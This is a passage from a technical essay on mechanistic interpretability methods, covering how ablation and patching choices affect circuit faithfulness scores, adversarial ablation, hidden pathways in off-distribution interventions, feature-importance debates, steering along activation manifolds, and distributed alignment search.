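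Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to anyone who does want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name. But zero ablation also removes constant offsets, so the circuit may include many parts that only keep activations at their usual level. Replacing activations with their mean over general text seems a better way to find that mechanism. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, chose this method for models trained on Python code. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the network that copies the name. In early experiments, patching easily produced good scores, but Gao and colleagues found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

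However, some of the variation in the IOI scores comes from differences in measurement rather than in the question being studied. No research question requires a mean over exactly seven prompts, for example. The sample size and the order of averaging are measurement choices, and some choices are better than others. Likewise, researchers who define a circuit by its connections should test it by ablating connections.

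The same circuit can perform very differently under different ablation methods. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, and tests the circuits by patching from a paired prompt. Under mean ablation instead, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00, while a third, in another model, still scored 0.92. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for refusing harmful requests that recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour when the other components took values from a paired prompt. Removing the surrounding computation outright moved the model towards complying instead.

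*CircuitKIT* also used circuits to decide which parts of a model to delete to make it smaller. Across ten selection methods, those that scored better under patching tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (rank correlation −0.78), so a circuit that does well under patching can be a poor guide to what to delete. This makes sense if deletion also destroys the constant information that patching leaves in place.

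### A benchmark with fixed interventions

If each study picks its own ablation, readers cannot tell whether a new method for finding circuits is better than an old one. Mueller and colleagues therefore fix the intervention in the MIB benchmark. Each example has one paired input, and everything outside the circuit takes its values from that input. The score is the baseline-corrected faithfulness described above, with m as the logit difference between the answers to the two inputs.

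Mueller and colleagues require each method to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and compute two summaries from the curve of faithfulness against size. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the full network. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 improves the first summary and worsens the second. The two summaries usefully separate two aims that the word "faithfulness" had covered: finding the parts that help with a task, and explaining everything the network does on it, including what works against the right answer.

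One weakness is that both areas are integrals over the proportion of connections, so circuits with more than half of the connections get half of the weight. Circuits with less than a tenth of the connections, which people have the best chance of understanding, get only a tenth of the weight.

Mueller and colleagues trained one model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they can check directly whether a method finds the right connections in it. For the other models, the benchmark shows which method scores best under a given intervention, but not whether the network uses the circuit that method finds. A search that optimises the score may find a circuit the network doesn't use.

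### The dispute over weight-sparse transformers

This possibility is central to a dispute about Gao and colleagues' models. They trained small transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then searched the models for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

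The circuit search attaches an on/off switch to every node, where a node is a neuron, a single attention-head channel, or a single coordinate that a block takes from or adds to the residual stream. Switching a node off replaces its value with its mean over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The aim is to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

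These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The one for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. When Gao and colleagues ablated a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

They also tested one circuit without any ablation. The circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. If the full network works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full network made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than any faithfulness score because it confirms a prediction about natural inputs.

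Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass causal scrubbing, but they think mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because an implausible internal state should harm performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable when the ablation is chosen without regard to the result. But their method uses gradient descent to choose ablations that leave the network performing well, so it can find the rare cases in which an implausible state helps.

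Jacob Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori largely reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, and then searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task. After a text like "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to output "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very few for a task the network never learned to do.

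In another experiment, the network had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name. The prompts used in the search always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full network gave the right pronoun on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it was not relying on the second method. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

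This is a positivity problem, like the one with two weights that natural runs could not separate. No prompt in the search set distinguished the two rules, so the loss couldn't favour the right one. Adding same-gender prompts would presumably help, but researchers would first have to think of the alternative rule.

Drori also compared how individual nodes behave in the full network and in the circuit. One node was positive for male names in the full network but negative for female names in the circuit. This change is fairly mild, since the node is higher for male names in both cases and only its level has shifted. Another node changed more seriously. At the end of the prompt, its value does not depend on the first name in the full network, but it signals that name's gender in the circuit. In the pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends strongly to the name attends equally to every token.

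Normalisation may be part of the explanation. Ablating most nodes makes the running vector smaller, so the network divides it by a smaller number before computing the logits. A few nodes that normally make a minor contribution can then determine the answer. When Drori held the divisor at its value in the full network, the circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts, they did better in one model but worse in another, so holding the divisor fixed does not solve the whole problem.

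However, Drori used zero ablation in these experiments because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, and later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful. A commenter on the post reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits. The results therefore show that this kind of search can find circuits the network doesn't use, but not that Gao and colleagues found such circuits. Their correct prediction about long lists is evidence that their network uses at least one of the circuits they found. Drori argues more broadly that researchers shouldn't judge methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given loss. This also applies to Li and Janson's finding that optimal ablation gives smaller circuits with lower loss.

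### Letting an adversary choose the ablation

Another reply to Drori suggests that such circuits may arise when the search ablates several very important nodes whose effects cancel out. Suppose a circuit adds 2 to the logit difference, while two components outside it, P and Q, add 3 and −3. The full network and the circuit alone both have a logit difference of 2, so the circuit gets a perfect score. But if only P is ablated, the logit difference is −1 and the network gives the wrong answer.

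The proposed remedy is to choose the ablation adversarially. The researcher decides which parts to keep, and an optimisation procedure searches for the most damaging way to ablate some of the others. In the example, it would ablate P and leave Q, so the researcher would have to include both in the circuit. If P and Q cancel on every input, though, a description without them still correctly describes how the network produces its answer. To pass the adversarial test, a circuit must account for everything influential that the network computes, including effects that cancel.

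*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies this test to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, but ablates parts of the weights instead of activations. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices that each respond to one direction and write to another. The adversary can remove each part outside the circuit completely, partly or not at all.

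For the text "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary search, which removes everything outside the circuit at once, found a circuit of six parts. The results for this circuit and for one found with the adversary were:

| Parts outside the circuit | Probability of "her", 6 parts | Probability of "her", 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
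| Partly removed at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts make sense, since some carry to the next position the information that "princess" is female, and others respond to the verb "lost". They also give the right answer for "The lady lost her crown". But they do better than the full model, because the ablation has removed computations that favour other words. This showed up only under the adversary, not under random ablation. Under the adversary, even the circuit of 150 parts gives a lower probability than the full model, so it is probably still incomplete.

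In a second example, the model has to close the bracket in the text "< u , v >". Bushnaq and colleagues removed the parts of the second layer's attention output that carry information about the open bracket. When they tested their circuit in the ordinary way, with everything outside it removed, the probability of the right token stayed near 1 without these parts. In the adversarial test, it fell to 0.021. As an independent check, they removed the same parts from the full model, and the probability fell from 0.547 to 0.015, which agrees with the adversarial test but not with the ordinary one.

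Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects a large share of published methods for finding circuits. The obvious next experiment is to run the adversarial test on a weight-sparse circuit, which nobody in the exchange with Drori reports having done.

It is unclear how strong the adversary should be. When it was optimised against the decomposition of the whole model, the KL divergence from the model's ordinary output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Some of that divergence may come from random interference between parts that the network doesn't use on the input in question. If so, testing with an unlimited adversary would lead to correct circuits being rejected too. The reply to Drori recommends making the adversary choose one ablation for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't tailor the interference to each input.

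## How interventions leave the natural distribution and when that matters

An adversary that searches for the most damaging ablation often drives the network into states that no input produces. Ordinary patching and ablation can do the same, even without such a search.

### A term that is normally zero

To see how this can mislead, add one term to the earlier network in which A = x, B = x and x is 0 or 1:

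y = 2A + B + 3·max(0, A − B)

A equals B on both inputs, so the new term is always zero and the output is still 0 or 3. When x = 1, A adds 2 to the output and B adds 1. Setting B to 0 removes that 1, but it also makes A − B equal 1, so the new term adds 3 and the output rises from 3 to 5. The measured effect of B is therefore 3 − 5 = −2, whereas without the new term it was 1.

B is naturally 0 whenever x = 0, but A = 1 and B = 0 never occur together, so this is a failure of positivity. Resampling produces the same pair whenever it draws B from a run with x = 0. When x = 1, mean ablation sets B to 0.5, which gives an output of 4, and optimal ablation with squared error sets B to 0.8, which gives 3.4. All of these ablations activate the extra term.

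Other interventions on the same network give correct results. Setting B to 1 when x = 0 makes A − B equal −1, so the extra term stays at zero and the output is 1, B's ordinary contribution. Setting A to 0 when x = 1 also gives 1, so the effect of A is 2, as before. Both runs contain the pair A = 0, B = 1, which no input produces. An unnatural state is therefore a reason to suspect a result but doesn't by itself make it wrong.

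### How patching produces unnatural states

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026), Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue geometrically that patching will eventually leave the natural distribution. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Take one activation at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and one at the top, (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the right-hand point into the top point gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore well outside the disc.

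These two points are an extreme choice. If natural activations cover the disc evenly, a patch between two random ones lands outside it only about one time in ten. But the argument applies to nearly every shape. Grant and colleagues prove that patching can leave any set that lacks some combination of the values its coordinates take. Patching can build the missing combination by starting from a natural activation with the right first coordinate, copying in the second coordinate from another natural activation, and continuing until all the coordinates are right. Since that combination is outside the set, at least one of these patches must leave it. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain every combination. In the small network, the natural pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and patching can also reach (0, 1) and (1, 0).

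The theorem does not determine how far a typical patch moves activations from the natural distribution, so Grant and colleagues measured this for three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions of an activation to patch. Sparse autoencoders approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often insert this approximation into the network in place of the original.

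Grant and colleagues compared the intervened activations with the natural ones each method was supposed to imitate. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations. This was true even for sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions are supposed to leave the activations unchanged. Grant and colleagues stress that these measurements show only that divergence occurs, and don't invalidate the methods or their conclusions.

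### Divergence that later layers ignore

Some changes to an activation make no difference to anything computed from it. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates. Adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other may take the activation far from any natural value, but the sum is the same. In general, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector with Wv = 0, then

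W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Grant and colleagues extend this to everything the network computes after the intervention. They call v behaviourally null for a set of activations if adding v to an activation in the set never changes the output.

They also describe a case where patching puts a natural value in an unnatural combination. Suppose coordinate b is 1 when another coordinate a is low and 3 when a is high, and later layers use only the sign of b. Patching b = 1 into a run where a is high creates a pair that no input produces, but the output does not change because b is still positive.

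Such divergence doesn't harm a claim about the output, but it can undermine a claim about the intermediate steps. In the sum example, the two terms each changed by 5, so a researcher measuring how much each coordinate contributes would get wrong numbers. Divergence can also be useful. A researcher who believes that later layers don't use a certain direction has to change the activation along that direction to test the belief.

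### Hidden pathways

The extra term in the small network is a hidden pathway: a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct another with mean-difference patching. An activation with four coordinates feeds three units:

u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

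The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this vector to the class B activations to turn them into class A.

| Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
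| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the decision to class A. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the decision goes through u1, as it does for natural class A inputs. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it depends entirely on u3, which is zero on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the added vector captures what the network uses to distinguish the classes.

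Grant and colleagues check their diagnosis by moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. This turns off u3, and the network no longer outputs class A. However, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations, and the sum for that average is also 0. The same correction therefore undoes the patch that worked through u1. The check removes the hidden pathway but doesn't distinguish the two patches, because an average of natural activations may not be natural.

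A patch can reproduce the expected output exactly even when no hidden pathway is involved. In another example from Grant and colleagues, y = h1 − h2 + h3/2 + h4/2, and h1 always equals h2, so the first two terms cancel on every input. One input gives the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) with y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) with y = −1. Copying h2 from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The same result would appear if h2 determined the answer, although only h3 and h4 matter in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues consider such perfect cancellation unlikely in practical models.

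### Changes that show up only in other contexts

An intervention may also look successful in every run that the experimenter tries and still have an unwanted effect elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the three-unit network with a number c that comes from the rest of the context, and give it a choice among three classes with the scores

A: u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3

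B: 0.25

C: u3 + c − 1

In an ordinary run, u3 is 0, so the network outputs class C only if c exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25. After the patch of (0, 0, 1, 0), u3 is 0.5. The scores for A and B are both 0.25, and the tie goes to A. The score for C is c − 0.5, so the network outputs C when c exceeds 0.75.

If all the test prompts have c near 0, an experimenter would see class A every time, as hoped. With c = 1, the same patch gives class C, which no natural activation would produce in that context. Adding test prompts helps only if they include such contexts, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and repeating interventions in varied contexts.

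### Why distance does not identify the harmful cases

The distance between a patched activation and natural ones can't, on its own, distinguish divergence that later layers ignore from divergence that activates a hidden pathway. In the small network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally far from the natural pairs, but only (1, 0) activates the extra term. A safeguard that discards results when the patched activation is too far from natural ones would therefore treat both pairs the same way.

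Nadaf therefore combines distance with effect size in a tool for reward models. When a patched activation is far from natural ones, the tool labels the divergence harmless if the patch has little effect and "pernicious" if it has a large one. But a patch that works through the natural mechanism can also have a large effect. For example, setting A to 0 when x = 1 creates an unnatural pair and changes the output by 2, which is the correct effect of A. This rule would still flag it.

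Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into language models so that they would know which successful interventions relied on them. They then scored distance measures by how often each assigned a larger distance to an intervention that relied on a hidden pathway than to one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. The distance to the nearest natural activation never scored above 0.62 on any task. On a task about gendered pronouns, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so interventions that relied on a hidden pathway were usually closer to natural activations than those that used the natural mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a small, ordinary-looking change was enough to activate a hidden pathway, while the natural mechanism often required a larger change.

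Looking at the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while restricting every later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the small network, this would mean holding the extra term at zero. Setting B to 0 then gives an output of 2, so B has the correct effect of 1. Scores were between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the scores for the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

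They then applied this test to the same models without any added pathways. For standard patching methods, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their natural ranges. This is reassuring for routine patching, at least on the simple grammatical tasks they tried. But in the models with built-in pathways, the test had detected at most 2.6% of the cases where only the combination of activations was unnatural, so it would probably have missed such cases in the models without them too.

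Another option is a control intervention that moves the activation just as far. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched two neighbouring token positions in Gemma 3. Before the patch, the activations at both positions had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to those of the clean run. Patching the first position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next one restored none. General disruption can't easily explain this difference. The difference could come from a hidden pathway that reads only from the first position, though there is no particular evidence of one.

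### The dispute over removing input features

Researchers who explain the predictions of ordinary statistical models have argued about the same problem for years. To measure how much an input feature such as a patient's age or weight matters, they remove it and see how the prediction changes. As with ablation, they have to choose a replacement value. They can draw it from the feature's overall distribution, which breaks its correlation with the other features, or from its distribution given the other features' values, which preserves the correlation.

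In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for breaking the correlation. Their example is the function f(x1, x2) = x1, which doesn't use x2. The two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If one replaces x1 with a draw from its distribution given x2, the draw always has the right value, so knowing x2 seems to be enough to predict the output, and x2 gets some of the credit. If one draws x1 independently of x2, x2 gets no credit because knowing it makes no difference.

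Their argument rests on a distinction between a feature of the world and the number that someone enters into the model. Changing a person's age in the world might change their income too. Changing only the number in the age field leaves the income field alone. The inputs are the causes of the output, whatever the causal relations between the real features, so the effect of fixing some inputs is

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

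where X_T are the fixed inputs and X_rest are the others, drawn from their usual joint distribution. On this view, a combination that never occurs in the world is no objection, because the question is how the function responds to its inputs.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) criticise a popular method that shuffles one feature's values among the cases in a dataset and measures how much worse the model predicts. They point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so these predictions depend on how the model extrapolates.

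One test used simulated data with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, these two ranked above three other features that had the same influence on the outcome, and often above a feature with 1.2 times their influence. When the features were uncorrelated, the rankings were correct. With linear models, the rankings were correct in both cases, because a linear model extrapolates along the same straight line it follows within the data.

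A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depended only on x1, but x2 was strongly correlated with x1. Within the range of the data, a random forest correctly gave x2 little influence. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, its predictions depended on both. Shuffling x2 moves many cases into those corners and makes x2 look important. By contrast, 100 neural networks trained on such data agreed with each other where there was data and varied widely elsewhere.

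*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) makes the same criticism, with examples of impossible cases such as retired children, and proposes ways of shuffling that stay closer to the data. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing replacements given the other features, or training a new model without the feature. But these methods can miss features that the original model uses. In the network with y = 2A + B, a new model without B can predict the output perfectly with y = 3A, so B would get no importance. The same is true of A. Retraining shows whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, not whether the original model uses it.

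*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes training the model on inputs with features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unusual. This is sensible for someone who is still building the model, but training an existing network this way changes the network that a researcher wants to understand.

### What each side gets right

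Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither way of removing features is right in general, and give two cases. In the first, applicants want to know what to change so that a bank's model predicts a lower risk of default. Breaking correlations identified features that, when changed, lowered the predicted risk much faster, because it gave credit only to features the model uses. In the second, biologists want to know which genes influence the response to a drug, regardless of which of several correlated genes their model happens to use. In a test with real gene measurements and a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, preserving correlations recovered more of the 40.

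Researchers who study a network's mechanism are interested in the model itself, as the applicants are and the biologists are not, but they want to know what it does on natural inputs rather than how to change its output. Both methods can fail these researchers. We can see this by treating A and B as input features and dividing the credit for the output of 3 when x = 1. The average output is 1.5, so the credit to divide is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The usual way to divide it is the Shapley value, which reveals the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected output.

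| Network and method | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, correlation preserved | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| y = 2A + B, correlation broken | 1 | 0.5 |
| With the extra term, correlation broken | 1.75 | −0.25 |

Preserving the correlation splits the credit equally, even though A has twice the weight of B. It also cannot distinguish the network with the extra term from the one without it, because it uses only natural pairs. Breaking the correlation gives sensible numbers for the network without the extra term. For the network with the term, it gives B negative credit, even though B never lowers the output on a natural input.

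Janzing and colleagues are right that −2 is a fact about the function. One could say that B has two roles, adding 1 to the output and keeping the extra term at zero. Both roles matter to someone who plans to prune the network, edit it or use it on new kinds of input, because any of these might produce A = 1 with B = 0. Hooker and Mentch are right that training on natural inputs does not constrain the output in that case. A network with −3 in place of 3 would have the same outputs on natural inputs, but setting B to 0 when x = 1 would give −1 instead of 5.

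So the same run can support one claim and be misleading about another. It proves that setting B to 0 raises the output when x = 1, which is all that someone who wants to control the output needs to know. It also proves that the output depends on B in at least some states. But it gives the wrong answer about how the network arrives at 3. Grant and colleagues define harm relative to the claim in this way, as do Liu and Chen, who add that an unnatural computation may be acceptable when the claim is only that changing some part of the network is sufficient to control its behaviour.

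Whether an activation is natural also depends on the set of inputs considered. A pair of activations that never occurs on IOI prompts may be common in legal documents or computer code. A pathway that looks hidden in an IOI experiment may therefore be the ordinary mechanism for another task, in which case its response is real but does not explain how the model performs IOI. Liu and Chen estimated natural ranges from the same template-based prompts on which they intervened, so they can't tell from their test whether a neuron outside its range is behaving in a way that never occurs naturally or in a way that occurs on other text.

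### Staying natural when controlling behaviour

Leaving the natural distribution can cause problems even if the aim is only control. Researchers often control a model by steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to move the output towards some concept. If the vector is too large, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers lie in order around a loop. The usual method moves the activations from one day to another in a straight line, which cuts across the empty middle of the loop. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages and moved the activations along it. On the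 way from Monday to Thursday, the curved path shifted the model's probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Straight paths made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and in some tasks shifted it to unrelated words.

They found the same advantage for months, letters and ages. Distances along the curve of activations also matched distances between the model's ordinary output distributions much better than straight-line distances did. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that steering along a fitted curve kept a model's number predictions closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line.

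*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) points out that fitting such a curve requires labelled examples and knowing in advance whether the concepts form a line or a loop. The paper's method instead learns the geometry from differences between the model's outputs and needs no labels for individual prompts. A point on the curve may also be natural only at the position where the experimenter inserts it. Activations at other positions still come from the original question, so later layers can receive a combination that no single question would produce.

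Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoid fitting a separate curve for each concept by training a diffusion model on a billion activations from the middle layer of a language model. Diffusion models, which are also used to generate images, work by gradually removing noise. To correct a steered activation, they mix it with an equal share of random noise and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result is closer to a typical activation but keeps much of the intended change. In tests on sentiment, personality traits and features from sparse autoencoders, the corrected activations produced more fluent text for the same strength of the concept.

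The diffusion model is still an imperfect standard for what is natural. Luo and colleagues compared generated and real activations using the Fréchet distance, which is zero when two sets have the same average and the same correlations. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the distance between generated and real activations was 5.93. That is better than the 6.91 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, but still well above the 2.60 between two samples of real activations. For a smaller language model, the best result was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between real samples. The diffusion model also handles only one token position and, in these tests, one layer at a time, so it can't detect an unnatural combination of activations at two positions that each look normal.

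### Staying natural when explaining behaviour

Grant and colleagues try to keep interventions natural while DAS is still learning which directions to patch. Suppose a patch should give the variable u the value 1 and leave the variable w at 2. They collect natural activations from inputs where u is 1 and w is 2, and average them to get a target, h_CL. The counterfactual latent loss then penalises the patched activation ĥ for differing from this target:

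L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

They add this loss, with an adjustable weight, to the usual loss that trains DAS to produce the expected answers. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

A second experiment used synthetic activations with two meaningful coordinates, 16 noise coordinates and ten classes. Grant and colleagues trained a small network to classify them, then compared DAS trained on the expected answers alone with DAS trained on the new loss alone. For this experiment, they applied the new loss only to the directions that carry the variables. The earth mover's distance from natural activations was 0.032 with training on the expected answers and 0.007 with the new loss. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.7% and 99.9%.

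The new loss also helped when directions learned on one group of classes were tested on another. Across 30 training runs, a smaller distance from natural activations correlated with higher accuracy on the other group. This is evidence that the learned directions were better, though the runs used different losses, which may explain part of the correlation.

The method has several limits. It reduces all divergence, including the kind that later layers ignore, and Grant and colleagues say that less divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The target is an average, which may be unnatural, as the average of the two class A activations was in their three-unit example. The method also requires natural inputs with the combination of values that the patch is meant to create. The dataset in the language-model experiment contained few of these, so Grant and colleagues had to generate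 one for each intervention. The small network has no input with A = 1 and B = 0, so the method has no activations to average for that combination.

Liu and Chen tried a penalty that measures divergence in the later layers instead of at the point of intervention. In GPT-2 small with hidden pathways built in, the penalty reduced the share of successful DAS interventions that relied mainly on those pathways from nearly all to less than 5% on the pronoun task. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. However, when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes on that task still relied on hidden pathways. The penalty can therefore steer DAS towards the natural mechanism when it is available, but doesn't reliably stop DAS from succeeding through hidden pathways otherwise.

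Moving an unnatural state back to a natural one can also change what an intervention tests. In the small network, a method that corrects (1, 0) must either return B to 1, which undoes the intervention, or set A to 0 as well, so that the experiment no longer tests B alone. The correction still makes sense for steering, where any fluent output with the right concept will do.

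## Learned interventions and pathways the network does not normally use

The penalties tested by Grant and colleagues and by Liu and Chen were both added to distributed alignment search (DAS), which needs such safeguards more than ordinary patching does. In ordinary patching, a researcher chooses an activation, patches it and observes the output. DAS starts from the output that a hypothesis predicts and searches for a direction that produces it when patched. If a hidden pathway produces that output more easily than the natural mechanism does, the search may well select that pathway instead.

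### How DAS finds a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method with a variant of the earlier example in which two neurons hold two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network has to answer "true" only if both inputs are 1:

H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2, H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2, O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

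The answer is "true" when O is positive. O is 0.08 for the input (1, 1) and negative for the other three inputs.

The hypothesis is that the network stores x1 and x2 separately before combining them. If so, giving the run on (0, 1) the stored value of x1 from the run on (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying one neuron again fails, since O only rises from −1.20 to −0.26, but a patch along (0.94, 0.34), the direction on which the network stores x1, raises O to 0.08. DAS looks for such directions as follows:

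1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record the activation from each, b and s.
2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, which expresses them in new coordinates. At the start of training, R is random.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation, and rotate back.
4. Continue the base run from the altered activation, and compare the output with the answer that the hypothesis predicts.
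5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more likely, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.

When k is 1, steps 2 and 3 amount to replacing b with

b + (v·s − v·b)v

where v is the direction that R turns into the first coordinate. This is the earlier recipe for setting one direction of an activation, with the new value taken from the source run. Researchers originally had to try out different values of k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version, Boundless DAS, that learns k along with the rotation.

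The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a small network that judges whether (w = x) = (y = z), which supports the hypothesis that it first works out whether w = x and whether y = z. They also reached 100% on a language model that judges whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". In that model, however, the subspace held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them, a difference that the perfect score did not reveal.

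### What the search can exploit

An experimenter can tune an intervention on a network over thousands of trials until the network responds as a theory predicts, because each trial takes a fraction of a second. Medical researchers don't tune treatments this way because each trial is too slow and expensive. The experimenter can also compute how a small change in each entry of v would affect the output, and use the result to guide the search. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so searching for a single direction there means adjusting 3,072 numbers.

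The loss in step 5 depends only on the output, so a direction that produces the predicted answer lowers the loss whatever route its effect takes through the network. Testing on new pairs can reveal that a direction works only for the training prompts, but not that it works through a route the network does not normally use. Researchers still tend to treat success as sufficient. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind DAS, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

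A search can find the wrong direction even without a hidden pathway. In the two-neuron example, a patch along (0.84, 0.54) raises O to 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the correct direction, so training that rewards a more confident "true" will select the wrong one. If the source is instead (1, 0), which differs from the base in both inputs, the correct direction still gives 0.08, but the other gives −0.15 and therefore the wrong answer. Training pairs that all differed only in x1 would not reveal this mistake. Many experiments use such pairs because they isolate the variable of interest.

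### A direction made of two inert parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a network in which a patch succeeds by the wrong route. It has three neurons and simply copies its input:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2·h2 + h3

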